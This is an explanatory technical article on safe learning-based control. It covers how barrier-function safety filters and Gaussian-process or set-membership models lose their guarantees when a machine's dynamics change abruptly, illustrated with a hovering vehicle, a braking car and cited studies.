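# Sudden changes in dynamics and the safety guarantees of models learned online

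## What does a safety guarantee built on a learned model assume?

Safe learning-based control is a branch of control engineering for machines whose response to commands is not exactly known. A controller is a program that reads a machine's sensors and sets its motors or valves many times a second. In this field, the controller estimates the unknown part of the response from measurements, often while the machine is running, and uses the estimate to keep the machine out of forbidden states, such as a drone hitting the ground. Researchers prove theorems about these controllers, typically of the form "with probability at least 99 percent, the machine never enters a forbidden state". Most of these theorems assume that the machine stays the same while the controller learns it, but real machines sometimes change within a fraction of a second, as when a motor fails or a load drops. Working out how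 much of a guarantee still holds after such a change requires knowing what the guarantee assumes when the machine does not change.

### The barrier condition and the safety filter

A system's dynamics are the rule x' = F(x, u), which gives its rate of change from its current state x and control input u. For a system that moves in steps, the rule gives the next state instead. The safe set contains the states that the designer allows. Engineers usually describe it with one function h, as the set of all x with h(x) ≥ 0, where h(x) = 0 marks the edge. A set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves it, and "safe" in this literature means that the safe set is forward invariant.

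Not every collection of acceptable states can have this property. A car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a wall has not hit anything yet, but braking cannot prevent a crash. In their tutorial *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) therefore require every state in the safe set to have an available input that keeps the system in the set. In their example of a car on a race track, the safe set stays farther from the track's edge at higher speeds, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn.

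Following every possible trajectory to check this would be hopeless. In the 1940s the mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed that it is enough to look at the edge: wherever h = 0, h must not be decreasing. That settles whether a set is invariant, but it gives a controller no instruction until the last moment. Some later methods demanded h' ≥ 0 everywhere, which is far too strict, since a drone under that rule could never descend. The modern version, whose history Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace, lets h fall but caps the speed of the fall according to how much of h remains:

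h' ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive constant. The general theory allows any increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0, but a linear function is common. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation, uses one in all its filters. A function h is a barrier function if there is always an available input that satisfies the condition.

The condition keeps h from becoming negative because it ensures that the product e^(αt)h never decreases. The product changes at the rate e^(αt)(h' + αh), which the condition makes zero or positive. Hence h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), and a system that starts with h ≥ 0 keeps h ≥ 0. Wang and colleagues give the corresponding bound for the general, nonlinear case. F does not appear in the argument, which holds even if F changes halfway, provided the inequality holds at every moment along the path the system actually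 takes.

A safety filter sits between the operator (or a task controller) and the motors. It replaces the proposed input with the closest input u that satisfies the barrier condition, h' ≥ −αh. In many machines the input enters the dynamics linearly, so the constraint is linear in u and the filter only has to solve a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that a computer can solve in real time. Ames and colleagues point out that if a disturbance pushes the system out of the safe set, −αh becomes positive, and the same condition forces the system back in.

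### A vehicle above a floor

Let a vehicle hover at a height of h metres above a floor. The height serves as both the state and the barrier function. It changes according to

h' = u + d

where u is the vertical speed that the controller sets, between −1 and 1 m/s, and d is the push of the air, also in m/s. Take α = 1 per second. The operator always commands full descent, u = −1, so whatever keeps the vehicle off the floor has to come from the filter.

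When d is known, the condition is u + d ≥ −h, and the filter outputs the larger of −1 and −h − d. In still air, the vehicle descends at full speed until it is 1 m above the ground. Its height then shrinks as e^(−t), to 37 cm after one second and 7 mm after five, and it never touches down.

The controller in this example measures d 50 times a second, each time with noise of standard deviation 0.5 m/s. From these readings it has computed the bound d ≥ −0.1. The filter must ensure safety for the worst value this bound allows, so it requires u − 0.1 ≥ −h and outputs the larger of −1 and 0.1 − h. The true d is 0, so the vehicle comes to rest where 0.1 − h = 0, at a height of 0.1 m. It stops above the floor because of the remaining uncertainty about d. If d had been −0.1, the vehicle would have sunk towards the floor without reaching it.

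A regime is a period during which the dynamics stay the same, or the dynamics that hold during that period. A regime change is an abrupt, unannounced switch from one regime to another. In the example, the change moves d from 0 to −0.6. The vehicle is strong enough for the new regime because it still climbs at 0.4 m/s when u = 1. If it hits the floor, the cause will therefore be the bound inside the filter, not the motors.

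### How the controller learns the unknown part

A common source for a bound like d ≥ −0.1 is Gaussian process regression, a method that learns a function from data and returns a mean prediction and a standard deviation at every point. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, derive it step by step. Call the unknown function f. The user first chooses a kernel k(x, z), a formula for how strongly the values of f at two points x and z should go together before any data arrive; a popular kernel decays with the squared distance between the points. The method then treats the values of f at any finite set of points as jointly Gaussian, with covariances from the kernel. Next come N noisy readings yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ, where the noise has variance s². Conditioning the joint distribution on the readings gives the mean and the variance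 at any point x:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x)

K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of measured points, k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each measured point, I is the identity matrix, and y lists the readings. The mean is a weighted sum of the readings. The variance is k(x, x), its value before any data, minus the reduction due to the measurements.

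The formula for σ² does not include the measured values y. As long as the kernel and the noise level stay fixed, the width of the band depends only on where and how often the controller measured. Surprising readings therefore move the mean but do not widen the band. This is harmless unless f changes, in which case the band can be misleadingly narrow.

The formulas simplify for the vehicle because the push d is the same at every height, so we can set k(x, z) = 1 for all x and z. The mean is the sum of the readings divided by N + 0.25, which is nearly their average, and σ = 0.5/√(N + 0.25). After 100 readings, or two seconds, σ is 0.05 m/s.

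### What the confidence bound assumes

A standard deviation is not yet a guarantee. The safety argument needs a confidence bound, a band that contains the true function with a stated probability:

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x), for every x and after every number of readings, with probability at least 1 − δ

The two "everys" are there because the controller's own choices, which depend on the data, decide where the system goes next. A band that is right 99 percent of the time at one point fixed in advance would not cover that. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a scaling factor that a computer can evaluate, drawn from a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori:

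β = B + (R/s) √( ln det(I + K/s²) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

B is a cap on the complexity of f, and R measures the size of the actual noise. If R = s = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and B = 1 for the vehicle, the band narrows to ±0.1 after about 660 readings, or 13 seconds, with β near 5.1. With β = 2, it would narrow that far in two seconds.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, studied a popular family of algorithms that tune a controller by trial while avoiding unsafe settings. To their knowledge, every earlier implementation replaced the proven β with a heuristic, usually the constant 2, and so lost its theoretical safety guarantee. Two standard deviations give the familiar interval of roughly 95 percent for a single constant like d at one moment chosen beforehand, but no theorem supports that number for all states and all moments together.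 Fiedler and colleagues' experiments showed significant violations of the bound even in fairly benign settings.

Even the proven β is valid only if its assumptions hold, and the assumption about noise is the easiest to relax. The standard version is that errors average to zero and have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, extend the bound to heavier tails and to errors that depend on one another, though when only the variance is known, their scaling factor can grow without limit as data accumulate. Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, use no probabilities and assume only a hard limit on each error.

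The complexity cap B is harder to justify. It bounds a norm of f defined by the kernel, which is large for functions that vary more sharply than the kernel leads one to expect. In the vehicle example, the norm of a constant push d is |d|, so setting B = 1 means assuming that the air never pushes faster than 1 m/s, which an engineer could defend. For a function of many state variables, Fiedler and colleagues hold that no one can currently derive such a cap from ordinary engineering knowledge. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) explains that estimates of the norm from data are generally too low, because the function of smallest norm that fits a finite set of exact values has a norm no larger than the true one.

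The kernel can also be wrong. In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026) tested several kernels on a small simulated system with a quadratic unknown part. Bands that should have contained the true value 95 percent of the time did so about 34 percent of the time with one common family of kernels and 74.5 percent with another. The system's dynamics did not change, so a guarantee of this type can fail even without a regime change.

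The remaining assumption, which the notation leaves implicit, is that f is one function that does not change. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, stress that the probability in the bound refers only to the noise, while the truth is "just some deterministic function". The bound is therefore strong enough that, according to Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, an adversary could pick the function, provided that its norm stays below the cap B. But the adversary can pick only once. If f changes between reading 300 and reading 301, the readings come from two functions, and raising B does not help, because a function of the state has only one value at each state. Making time an input of f avoids this problem but has a drawback. The Bayesian view, which treats f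 as random, has the same limitation if f is drawn only once.

It follows that δ = 0.01 is an allowance for unlucky noise. It contains nothing for the chance that a motor fails.

### The bound as a worst case inside the filter

Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions*, start from a rough model of the machine and learn only the discrepancy between the h' that the model predicts and the true one. Their filter then demands

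h'ₘ(x, u) + μ(x, u) − βσ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x)

where h'ₘ is the model's prediction, and μ and σ belong to the learned discrepancy. (They allow a general increasing function of h on the right.) The left side is the lowest value of h' that the band permits. If even that value satisfies the barrier condition, the true one does too, so long as the band contains the truth. For the hovering vehicle h'ₘ = u, μ = 0 and βσ = 0.1, which gives back u − 0.1 ≥ −h. Jagtap, Pappas and Zamani (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Gaussian Processes*, had earlier built in the same worst case by requiring an input that works for every error in the band.

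Castañeda and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated cruise control. The controlled car has a target speed of 24 m/s and follows a car travelling at 14 m/s. It must keep a gap of at least 1.8 seconds' travel, so h is the gap minus 1.8 times its speed. The controller starts with no data and the wrong values for the car's mass and rolling resistance.

Besides widening the gap, a large σ can leave no input that satisfies the worst-case condition. A car that has never braked, for instance, has no data on how it brakes. The algorithm therefore keeps checking whether its estimate of the effect of at least one safe direction of control is accurate enough. When the estimate becomes too uncertain, the algorithm applies an input in that direction and records what happens. A loose error bound can also leave no admissible input. Teutsch and colleagues tested three bounds on a one-dimensional safe-control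 problem and counted the share of 1,000 test states in which an admissible input existed. The bound from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis, which is valid but wide, gave the lowest share.

### The guarantee, line by line

Castañeda and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trajectory that starts in the safe set stays in it for as long as the trajectory exists. Only some of the six steps in their proof require f to stay fixed.

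1. Each reading is f(xᵢ, uᵢ) plus noise, with the same f for the oldest reading and the newest. *Needs a fixed f.*
2. The function h is a barrier function for the real machine, so in every state some input satisfies the true condition. *Needs this of whatever dynamics hold at the moment.* A change may leave it intact. The hovering vehicle keeps such an input as long as d ≥ −1, so a jump to −0.6 does no harm here.
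3. With probability at least 1 − δ, |f − μ| ≤ βσ for all states, inputs and numbers of readings. *Needs a fixed f.*
4. The filter's worst-case problem has a solution at every moment. *Does not need a fixed f.* The check uses only the learned μ and σ, so the filter can go on finding solutions after the machine has changed.
5. The applied input satisfies the worst-case condition, the truth lies inside the band, and so the true h' is at least −αh. *Needs a fixed f*, because the band comes from past readings and the inequality concerns the present.
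6. Since h' ≥ −αh at all times, h never becomes negative. *Does not need a fixed f.* This is the argument with e^(αt), plus some smoothness conditions that make sure the trajectory exists.

An abrupt change therefore leaves the calculus in step 6 valid, but step 5 no longer provides the inequality it depends on. Step 4 makes this worse in practice because the filter still calculates that the constraint holds, so it reports no error.

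Safety guarantees for controllers that learn online, meaning from data that arrive during operation, also assume that the dynamics stay the same. In *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics*, Dhiman, Khojasteh and colleagues (2020) motivate online learning by the need for safe adaptation "in changing operational conditions", yet the function they learn, F(x), does not depend on time. The theorem of Tonini and colleagues (2026) likewise assumes |g − μ| ≤ βσ for an unknown g that depends only on the state. Castañeda and colleagues recommend discarding old data when the data set grows too large, but their reason is computing time.

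### Noise, drift and abrupt change

Readings can differ from a prediction even when f has not changed. Thermal noise in a resistor, for example, makes a sensor's output fluctuate around the correct value, and Teutsch and colleagues cite it as a case that Gaussian distributions describe well. More readings average this noise out, and the confidence bound is designed to account for it. The fluctuations can be large. With a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, the hovering vehicle's sensor returns −0.6 m/s or lower nearly six times a second in still air.

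Slow drift is a real change in f that happens in small steps. Scampicchio and colleagues mention a robot arm whose behaviour shifts over time under mechanical stress. Drift also violates the fixed-function assumption, but if the designer can bound its speed, they can use that bound in calculations. Suppose the push on the vehicle went from 0 to −0.6 m/s evenly over ten minutes. It would take 100 seconds to reach the edge of the learned band at −0.1 m/s, and the controller would take 5,000 readings in that time.

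When a motor fails, f abruptly becomes a different function, and no limit on its rate of change applies across the failure. Readings taken before the failure may be useless for estimating f after it. In the vehicle's case, d falls from 0 to −0.6 within the 0.02 seconds between two readings, while the vehicle hovers 0.1 m above the floor and its filter assumes d ≥ −0.1.

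## What goes wrong when the dynamics change suddenly?

When the push on the hovering vehicle drops to −0.6 m/s, the filter keeps using a bound learned in the old regime. A sudden change can also invalidate the barrier function, and then even a perfect model of the new regime does not restore the guarantee.

### A confident model of the old regime

Suppose the controller has 100 readings from the old regime, averaging 0, and 5 from the new one, averaging −0.6. The prior variance is 1 and the noise variance 0.25, as before. The Gaussian process formulas for a constant then give

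μ = 5 × (−0.6) / (105 + 0.25) ≈ −0.03

σ = 0.5 / √105.25 ≈ 0.05

The true push lies nearly 12 standard deviations below the mean. The five contradictory readings lowered the model's uncertainty σ from 0.0499 to 0.0487, even though its predictions had become wrong. The confidence band reaches down to −0.13 m/s with β = 2, and to −0.27 m/s with the proven β, which is about 4.9 here.

If the controller keeps all its readings, the proven band needs about 450 new readings, or 9 seconds, before it contains −0.6 again. The band with β = 2 needs about 3,500 readings, or 70 seconds. A vehicle that uses the β = 2 band and hovers at 0.1 m hits the floor in about a fifth of a second.

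This happens because the formula for σ² does not include y. *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes* (2026) notes that the covariance between any two points does not depend on the observed values either. As *Learning a Spatial Field in Minimum Time with a Team of Robots* (2019) explains, a planner that knows where its robots will measure can compute the variance everywhere before they take any readings. The same paper notes that the variance does depend on the readings if the program re-estimates the kernel's settings or the noise level from the data. That would hardly help the vehicle, because refitting the noise variance to all 105 readings raises it from 0.25 to about 0.27 and gives a σ of 0.050.

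Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, call this the stale data problem. They study controllers that learn from repeated trial runs to collect as much reward as possible. In one test, they let a simulated pendulum learn for ten runs and then gradually halved its maximum torque. A controller that fitted its Gaussian process to all past data kept losing reward at a steady rate relative to the best policy for the weakened pendulum. Two versions that discarded old data recovered. On a radio-controlled car with fading throttle, the controller that kept all its data became unable to complete a parking manoeuvre, but a version that periodically emptied its memory could still do it. These experiments measure lost reward, not safety violations. The actuators also weakened over several runs, and Iten and colleagues leave abrupt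 shifts to future work.

The average of the five new readings lies more than 2.5 standard deviations below what the old model predicts for an average of five, which is a warning that the dynamics may have changed. But the formulas for μ and σ don't include that comparison, so a separate test is needed to make it and trigger a wider band. *ARCADE* (2025), a method for robot control, for example, multiplies the model's covariance by a fixed factor whenever it detects a change.

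### Parameter sets that cannot grow back

Some controllers do without probabilities and keep a set of possible parameter values. They assume a hard limit on each measurement error, so every measurement rules out the values that would need a larger error to explain it. Engineers call this set-membership identification. Lopez, Slotine and How (2020), in *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, combine it with a safety filter and demonstrate the result on the pitch of a simulated aircraft with uncertain aerodynamics. Their update is

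Θ_new = Θ_old ∩ Ξ

where Θ is the set of values still possible and Ξ is the set that the measurements allow. An intersection is never larger than either of its parts, so Θ can only shrink.

The filter keeps the system away from the edge of the safe set by a margin that grows with the largest parameter error still possible. Lopez and colleagues prove that the system remains safe through the updates as long as this error only decreases, but they treat the true parameter as one fixed value. AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026) point out in *LBA-CBF* that the set of possible parameters does not expand again when the dynamics change.

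Suppose the hovering vehicle has a sensor whose error is equally likely to be anything between −1 and 1 m/s. A reading y is then consistent with values of d from y − 1 to y + 1. While d is 0, readings near −1 or 1 narrow the range of possible values, say to [−0.1, 0.1]. Now d falls to −0.6. A reading of −1.0 is consistent with values from −2 to 0, so the range shrinks to [−0.1, 0], which is half as wide as before and still excludes the true value. A reading below −1.1 is consistent only with values below −0.1, so no value remains and the range is empty.

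An empty set can serve as an alarm. *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes* (2026) proves that if the true parameters and the initial state belong to the initial sets, they also belong to every updated set, so no updated set can be empty. If one does become empty, at least one of the proof's assumptions is false. The false assumption may not be that the parameters are constant, because an error limit that is too tight or a model with the wrong form can empty a set even when the machine hasn't changed. An empty set therefore proves a regime change only if the designer can vouch for all the other assumptions.

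Tsolakis, Ferranti and Reppa (2024), in *Set-Membership Estimation for Fault Diagnosis of Nonlinear Systems*, built such an alarm for a simulated ship with three thrusters. Each parameter is the fraction of its thrust that one thruster still delivers. On a healthy ship, ignoring measurement noise left the set empty several times and caused false alarms, which accounting for the noise prevented. In another run, the right thruster dropped to 20 percent of its thrust at 20 seconds. The alarm came at 20.56 seconds when the program described the set with a close-fitting polytope, and at 21 seconds when it used a box, because the box included extra values that still agreed with the new data. After the alarm, the program restarts from the initial set.

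Until the set becomes empty, we cannot tell from it whether it contains the true parameter. Mild changes take the longest to detect. For the hovering vehicle, one reading in four is low enough to empty the range after the drop to −0.6, so the alarm typically takes less than a tenth of a second. After a drop to −0.15, only one reading in 40 is, and the average wait is 0.8 seconds. The set can also become very small if the old regime lasts a long time. *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2019) proves that, under suitable conditions on the inputs and disturbances, the set converges to the true constant parameter. A set that has shrunk almost to a point excludes the true parameter of nearly every new regime, but it also takes less contrary evidence to empty.

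Dilating the set a little at every step lets it follow a moving parameter. *Safe On-Orbit Dislodging of Deployable Structures via Robust Adaptive MPC* (2025) does this for a spacecraft that frees a stuck structure on another spacecraft. But the dilation has to cover the largest change possible in one step. To allow for a drop of 0.6 m/s between two readings, the hovering vehicle would have to widen its range by 0.6 m/s fifty times a second, which would undo most of what it had learned.

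### When no input can prevent the violation

In the cases so far, the vehicle could have stayed safe if the controller had known the new dynamics. A car that loses half its braking force may be unable to stay safe even if the controller knows the new dynamics.

A car driving straight at a wall needs a stopping distance of v²/(2b), where v is its speed and b its maximum deceleration. With p for the distance to the wall, the braking example in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* gives a suitable barrier function for an approaching car:

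h = p − v²/(2b)

A car is travelling at v = 20 m/s, p = 40 m from a wall, and its brakes can slow it at b = 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is 25 m, so h = 15 m. Then the brakes lose half their force. Now b is 4 m/s² and the stopping distance is 50 m, so the car is 10 m too close to stop in time. Its filter still uses the old b and computes h = 15 m. Even if the driver brakes fully as soon as the brakes weaken, the car hits the wall at about 9 m/s.

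When the brakes failed, the true safe set shrank and left the car outside it. Step 2 of the proof by Castañeda and colleagues then no longer holds, because it requires that some available input satisfy the true barrier condition. More data or a faster estimator cannot bring the car back into the safe set, so the only protection is to leave extra distance before the brakes fail.

Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, simulated a less hopeless case. One vehicle tries to drive north while another tries to ram it. An engine failure halves the first vehicle's maximum turning rate, from 5 to 2.5 radians per second, and later the engine recovers. When the engine fails, the vehicle is in a state from which the pursuer can force a collision if it acts optimally. They compared two controllers from that state. One used the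 safe set for the reduced turning rate and steered away at once. By the time the engine recovered, the vehicle had just reached a state that was safe at the full turning rate, and it narrowly escaped. The other controller kept the old safe set, in which the state still counted as safe, so it continued north and began to evade only at that set's boundary. The vehicles collided.

So responding quickly is worthwhile even when the safety guarantee no longer holds. But the controller that escaped was given the new turning rate and did not have to infer it. It also could not have guaranteed an escape if the engine had stayed broken.

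### Barrier functions that change with the dynamics

The hovering vehicle's controller sets its vertical speed, so each input affects the height in the next step. Most machines respond less directly. A drone's motors, for example, produce acceleration, which changes the speed first and the height one step later. By then it may be too late to correct a fast descent, so a barrier condition on h alone is not enough.

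The usual solution adds intermediate barrier functions. In the version that AL-Sunni and colleagues use for systems that move in steps, the case where the input first affects h after two steps looks like this:

ψ₁(x) = h(x⁺) − (1 − α₁) h(x)

ψ₂(x, u) = ψ₁(x⁺) − (1 − α₂) ψ₁(x)

Here x⁺ is the next state, and α₁ and α₂ are constants above 0 and at most 1. The input first appears in ψ₂, and the filter enforces ψ₂ ≥ 0. If ψ₁ ≥ 0 now, this ensures that ψ₁ ≥ 0 at the next step. While ψ₁ ≥ 0, h keeps at least a fraction 1 − α₁ of its value at each step, so it cannot become negative. If the input takes r steps to affect h, there are r − 1 intermediate functions, and all of them must start at zero or above.

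The weak point is x⁺, which depends on the dynamics. The height h is the same number in every regime, but ψ₁ is not. Let the hovering vehicle's controller set the acceleration, and let v be its vertical speed relative to the air. With 50 steps a second and α₁ = 0.02,

ψ₁ = 0.02 (h + v + d)

At a height of 0.5 m, with v = −0.3 m/s in still air, the bracket is 0.2. When d drops to −0.6, the bracket becomes −0.4 and the proof no longer applies, even though the vehicle is still 0.5 m above the floor.

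AL-Sunni and colleagues rule this out with an assumption that they call regime-change compatibility. Write θₖ for the regime at step k. For every step and every intermediate function, they require:

if ψ_q(xₖ₊₁; θₖ) ≥ 0, then ψ_q(xₖ₊₁; θₖ₊₁) ≥ 0

If an intermediate function is non-negative at the new state under the old dynamics, the switch to the new dynamics must not make it negative. This condition holds automatically when the input affects h in a single step, because then there are no intermediate functions. In the safety theorem, the filter ensures that all the functions are non-negative at the new state under the old dynamics, and the condition keeps them non-negative under the new dynamics, so the same argument applies at the next step. The theorem also has conditions on the set of candidate models that the filter compares.

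The vehicle may still be able to avoid the floor when ψ₁ is negative. In the example it is sinking at 0.9 m/s, and if it can accelerate upwards at 2 m/s², full thrust stops it about 30 cm above the floor. However, the filter may not command full thrust. Suppose it learns the new d immediately, has α₂ = 0.02 and keeps receiving the command to descend. Its condition ψ₂ ≥ 0 only requires ψ₁ to recover by 2 percent per step. The filter starts with an upward acceleration of 1.3 m/s² and then reduces it, and the vehicle touches the floor after about 1.2 seconds, even though the filter has used the correct dynamics and met its condition at every step. A larger α₂ would have prevented the contact by making ψ₁ recover faster.

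AL-Sunni and colleagues assume compatibility rather than derive it from the filter's design. Whether it holds depends on the state at the moment of the switch and on the direction of the change. If the air had started pushing the vehicle upwards, ψ₁ would have increased. A designer who knows that d may drop to −0.6 could enforce compatibility by keeping h + v ≥ 0.6 in still air, but the vehicle could never hover below 60 cm.

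## Can safety be guaranteed with no assumption about the change?

Safety cannot be guaranteed without some assumption about the change. A controller chooses its inputs based on past data, and past data cannot rule out a change that has not happened yet. This holds for every learning method, however good its estimates are.

### Two worlds with the same data

Any controller is a rule π that turns the readings so far into the next input:

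uₖ = π(y₀, y₁, …, yₖ)

Two worlds can have identical dynamics until step k and differ from then on. Their readings up to step k are the same, so the controller applies the same input uₖ in both. If no single input is safe in both worlds, the controller fails in at least one of them.

Choosing the input at random does not help. Every input is unsafe in at least one of the two worlds, so the probabilities of staying safe in each world add up to at most 1. In at least one world, the probability of staying safe is therefore at most one half, far below the usual 99 percent.

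Suppose the hovering vehicle flies inside a horizontal duct with a floor and a ceiling. The air is still until step k, then pushes at −0.6 m/s in one world and +0.6 m/s in the other. A controller that knew the push could hold the vehicle's height in either world. But the controller can't tell the worlds apart until the next reading, 0.02 seconds later. By then the vehicle's heights in the two worlds differ by 1.2 × 0.02 m, or 2.4 cm, whatever input the controller chose. If the duct leaves the vehicle less than 2.4 cm of room, the vehicle hits the floor in one world or the ceiling in the other.

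With a noise of 0.5 m/s, that next reading still indicates the wrong world about one time in nine. The average of four readings is wrong less than 1 percent of the time, but a controller that waits for them needs nearly 10 cm of room. Even this assumes the controller knows when the change happened.

*Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) studies how to learn an unknown system safely by choosing where each trial run begins. This is also impossible with no knowledge of the dynamics, because from any starting point some conceivable dynamics would quickly take the system out of the safe region. The method starts with a set U₀ of dynamics that the designer considers possible and narrows it after each trial, as set-membership identification does. It allows a starting point only if it is safe under all the dynamics that remain. For a linear system with n state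 variables, the algorithm either learns the dynamics in at most n one-step trials or proves that no method can learn them safely.

As the set shrinks, more starting points become available, but only if the dynamics stay fixed. If they can switch to any member of U₀ at any moment, past trials do not narrow down what can happen at the next step, and only the original starting points remain safe.

In *Safety control of hidden mode hybrid systems*, Verma and Del Vecchio (2011) prove a related result for regimes that the controller cannot observe. In their example, a computer-controlled car and a human-driven car approach the same intersection, and the computer cannot observe whether the human is accelerating, coasting or braking. They compute the states from which no control rule can avoid a collision in every regime that fits the data. They show that when regimes have no minimum duration, as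 in their model, these states are the same whether the controller is given the current regime or only the set of regimes that could follow from it. For example, detecting that the human is braking adds no safe states if the human may accelerate a moment later.

One step of ignorance can be enough to defeat every controller. Guo, in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, considers the system

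xₖ₊₁ = Aₖxₖ + uₖ + noise

where Aₖ switches between two values, A₁ and A₂, with probability p at each step, and the controller never observes Aₖ directly. Some control rule keeps the mean square of x bounded if and only if

(A₂ − A₁)² p(1 − p) < 1

The case of large x explains the condition. The noise is then negligible, so the last step reveals the previous value of A, but the current value is still uncertain, with variance (A₂ − A₁)² p(1 − p). The best input cancels the expected value of Aₖxₖ, which leaves an error whose mean square is that variance times xₖ². If the variance is 1 or more, the errors do not shrink in mean square. A₁ and A₂ must therefore differ by less than about 10 if the chance of switching is 1 percent per step, and by less than 2 if it is 50 percent. Meeting the condition does not guarantee safety, because x can leave any particular safe set even when its mean square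 is bounded.

Some prior limit is necessary even for dynamics that never change. *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?* (Xie and Guo, 2000) replaces Aₖxₖ with a fixed but unknown function f(xₖ) and assumes bounded noise. If L is the limit on how steeply f can rise or fall over long distances, a single control rule can stabilise the system for every such f only if L is below 3/2 + √2, or about 2.9.

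### Changes that no input can offset

The controller lacked information in the duct. The car that lost half its braking force had a different problem, which the hovering vehicle can also have.

If the push d on the hovering vehicle falls to −1.2 m/s, the vehicle sinks at 0.2 m/s even at full climb. It reaches the floor in 3 seconds from a height of 0.6 m and in 50 seconds from 10 m. Starting higher delays this, but no height is safe indefinitely if d can stay below −1 m/s. If d has no limit at all, extra height does not guarantee any delay. From 10 m, a downward push stronger than 501 m/s would bring the vehicle to the floor before the next reading. Air does not move that fast near the ground, but ruling out such a push is already an assumption about the change.

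A milder version happened on the International Space Station. After the Nauka module docked, a software failure fired its thrusters, and the station lost control of its orientation for 45 minutes. Other thrusters worked against the misfire until Nauka ran out of fuel. Bouvier and Ornik (2022) use this case to motivate *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority*, which examines when the working actuators of a linear system can still steer it to a target, whatever the faulty ones do.

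Bouvier and Ornik's answer uses a set Z, which contains the control left after the working actuators cancel the worst possible misfire. If the air can push the hovering vehicle at up to 0.6 m/s in either direction, Z runs from −0.4 to 0.4 m/s. If the air can push at more than 1 m/s, Z is empty. They assume that sensors report the output of every actuator, including faulty ones, in real time, so even a controller with no detection delay fails when Z is empty.

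### What a guarantee needs at minimum

For each possible regime f, let S_f be the set of states from which a controller that knew f could stay safe for good. A guarantee that covers an unannounced change then needs at least

- a known set of regimes to which the system may switch, and
- a state from which one input policy keeps the system safe in all of these regimes until the data can tell them apart, and leaves it inside S_f for the true f.

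Since the change can come at any time, the controller always has to stay in such states, even during years without a failure. The policy may respond to the readings, but it has to be the same policy in every regime.

For the hovering vehicle, suppose d can drop to −0.6 and the controller holds u = 0 until it detects the change. The vehicle loses 6 cm of height every tenth of a second until then. From its resting height of 0.1 m, the controller has a sixth of a second to detect the change before the height reaches zero.

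A filter can also keep the vehicle safe without recognising the change. If it assumes d ≥ −0.6 from the start, it requires u − 0.6 ≥ −h and outputs the larger of −1 and 0.6 − h. In still air the vehicle then settles at 0.6 m instead of 0.1 m. When d drops to −0.6, the height changes at the rate (0.6 − h) − 0.6 = −h, so it shrinks as e^(−t). The vehicle sinks to 22 cm after one second and 3 cm after three, and never touches the floor. The guarantee holds through the change, but the vehicle always flies half a metre higher than necessary in still air.

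The height of 0.6 m comes from setting α = 1. The vehicle settles at 0.6/α metres, so α = 5 would lower it to 12 cm. With 50 steps a second, α cannot exceed 50, because above that the filter could let the vehicle lose more than its remaining height in one step. At α = 50 the margin is 1.2 cm, the distance a push of −0.6 m/s moves the vehicle between two readings. A real vehicle would need a larger margin because its motors take time to respond.

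In *Provably-Correct Fault Tolerant Control with Delayed Information*, Yang and Ozay build the same requirement into controllers for systems with a finite number of states. They call the time between a fault and its detection the "uninformed execution horizon". To handle this delay, they allow only actions that would also keep the system safe under the next possible fault.

Yang and Ozay demonstrate this on a toy system with five states, one of them forbidden. If the controller learns of the fault immediately, it can start from three of the states. If detection takes time, it can start from only two, because in the third the healthy system's task requires an action that could lead the faulty system to a state from which it cannot avoid the forbidden one. The length of a finite delay does not matter, because the allowed actions stay safe under the fault indefinitely. The method still needs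 a known list of faults, and no second fault may occur before the controller has detected the first.

### Where the argument does not apply

The two-worlds argument depends on the data being identical in both worlds. If a sensor detects the change before it can do harm, the data differ and the controller can respond differently. For example, a current sensor on a drone's motor may register a failure before the drone loses any height.

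*On the Value of Preview Information For Safety Control* (2021) analyzes how much advance notice of a disturbance helps. For a special class of linear systems with n state variables and no limit on the input, notice beyond n steps adds no safe states. With a limited input, longer notice can help. The hovering vehicle needs a height of 2 m to survive a ten-second push of −1.2 m/s, and with about two seconds' notice it can climb there from 0.1 m.

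The argument also allows guarantees that hold on average. An engineer who knows that a motor fails once in 10,000 hours can add that risk to δ and guarantee safety with a slightly lower probability. The failure rate is then the assumption about the change, and the guarantee depends on its accuracy.

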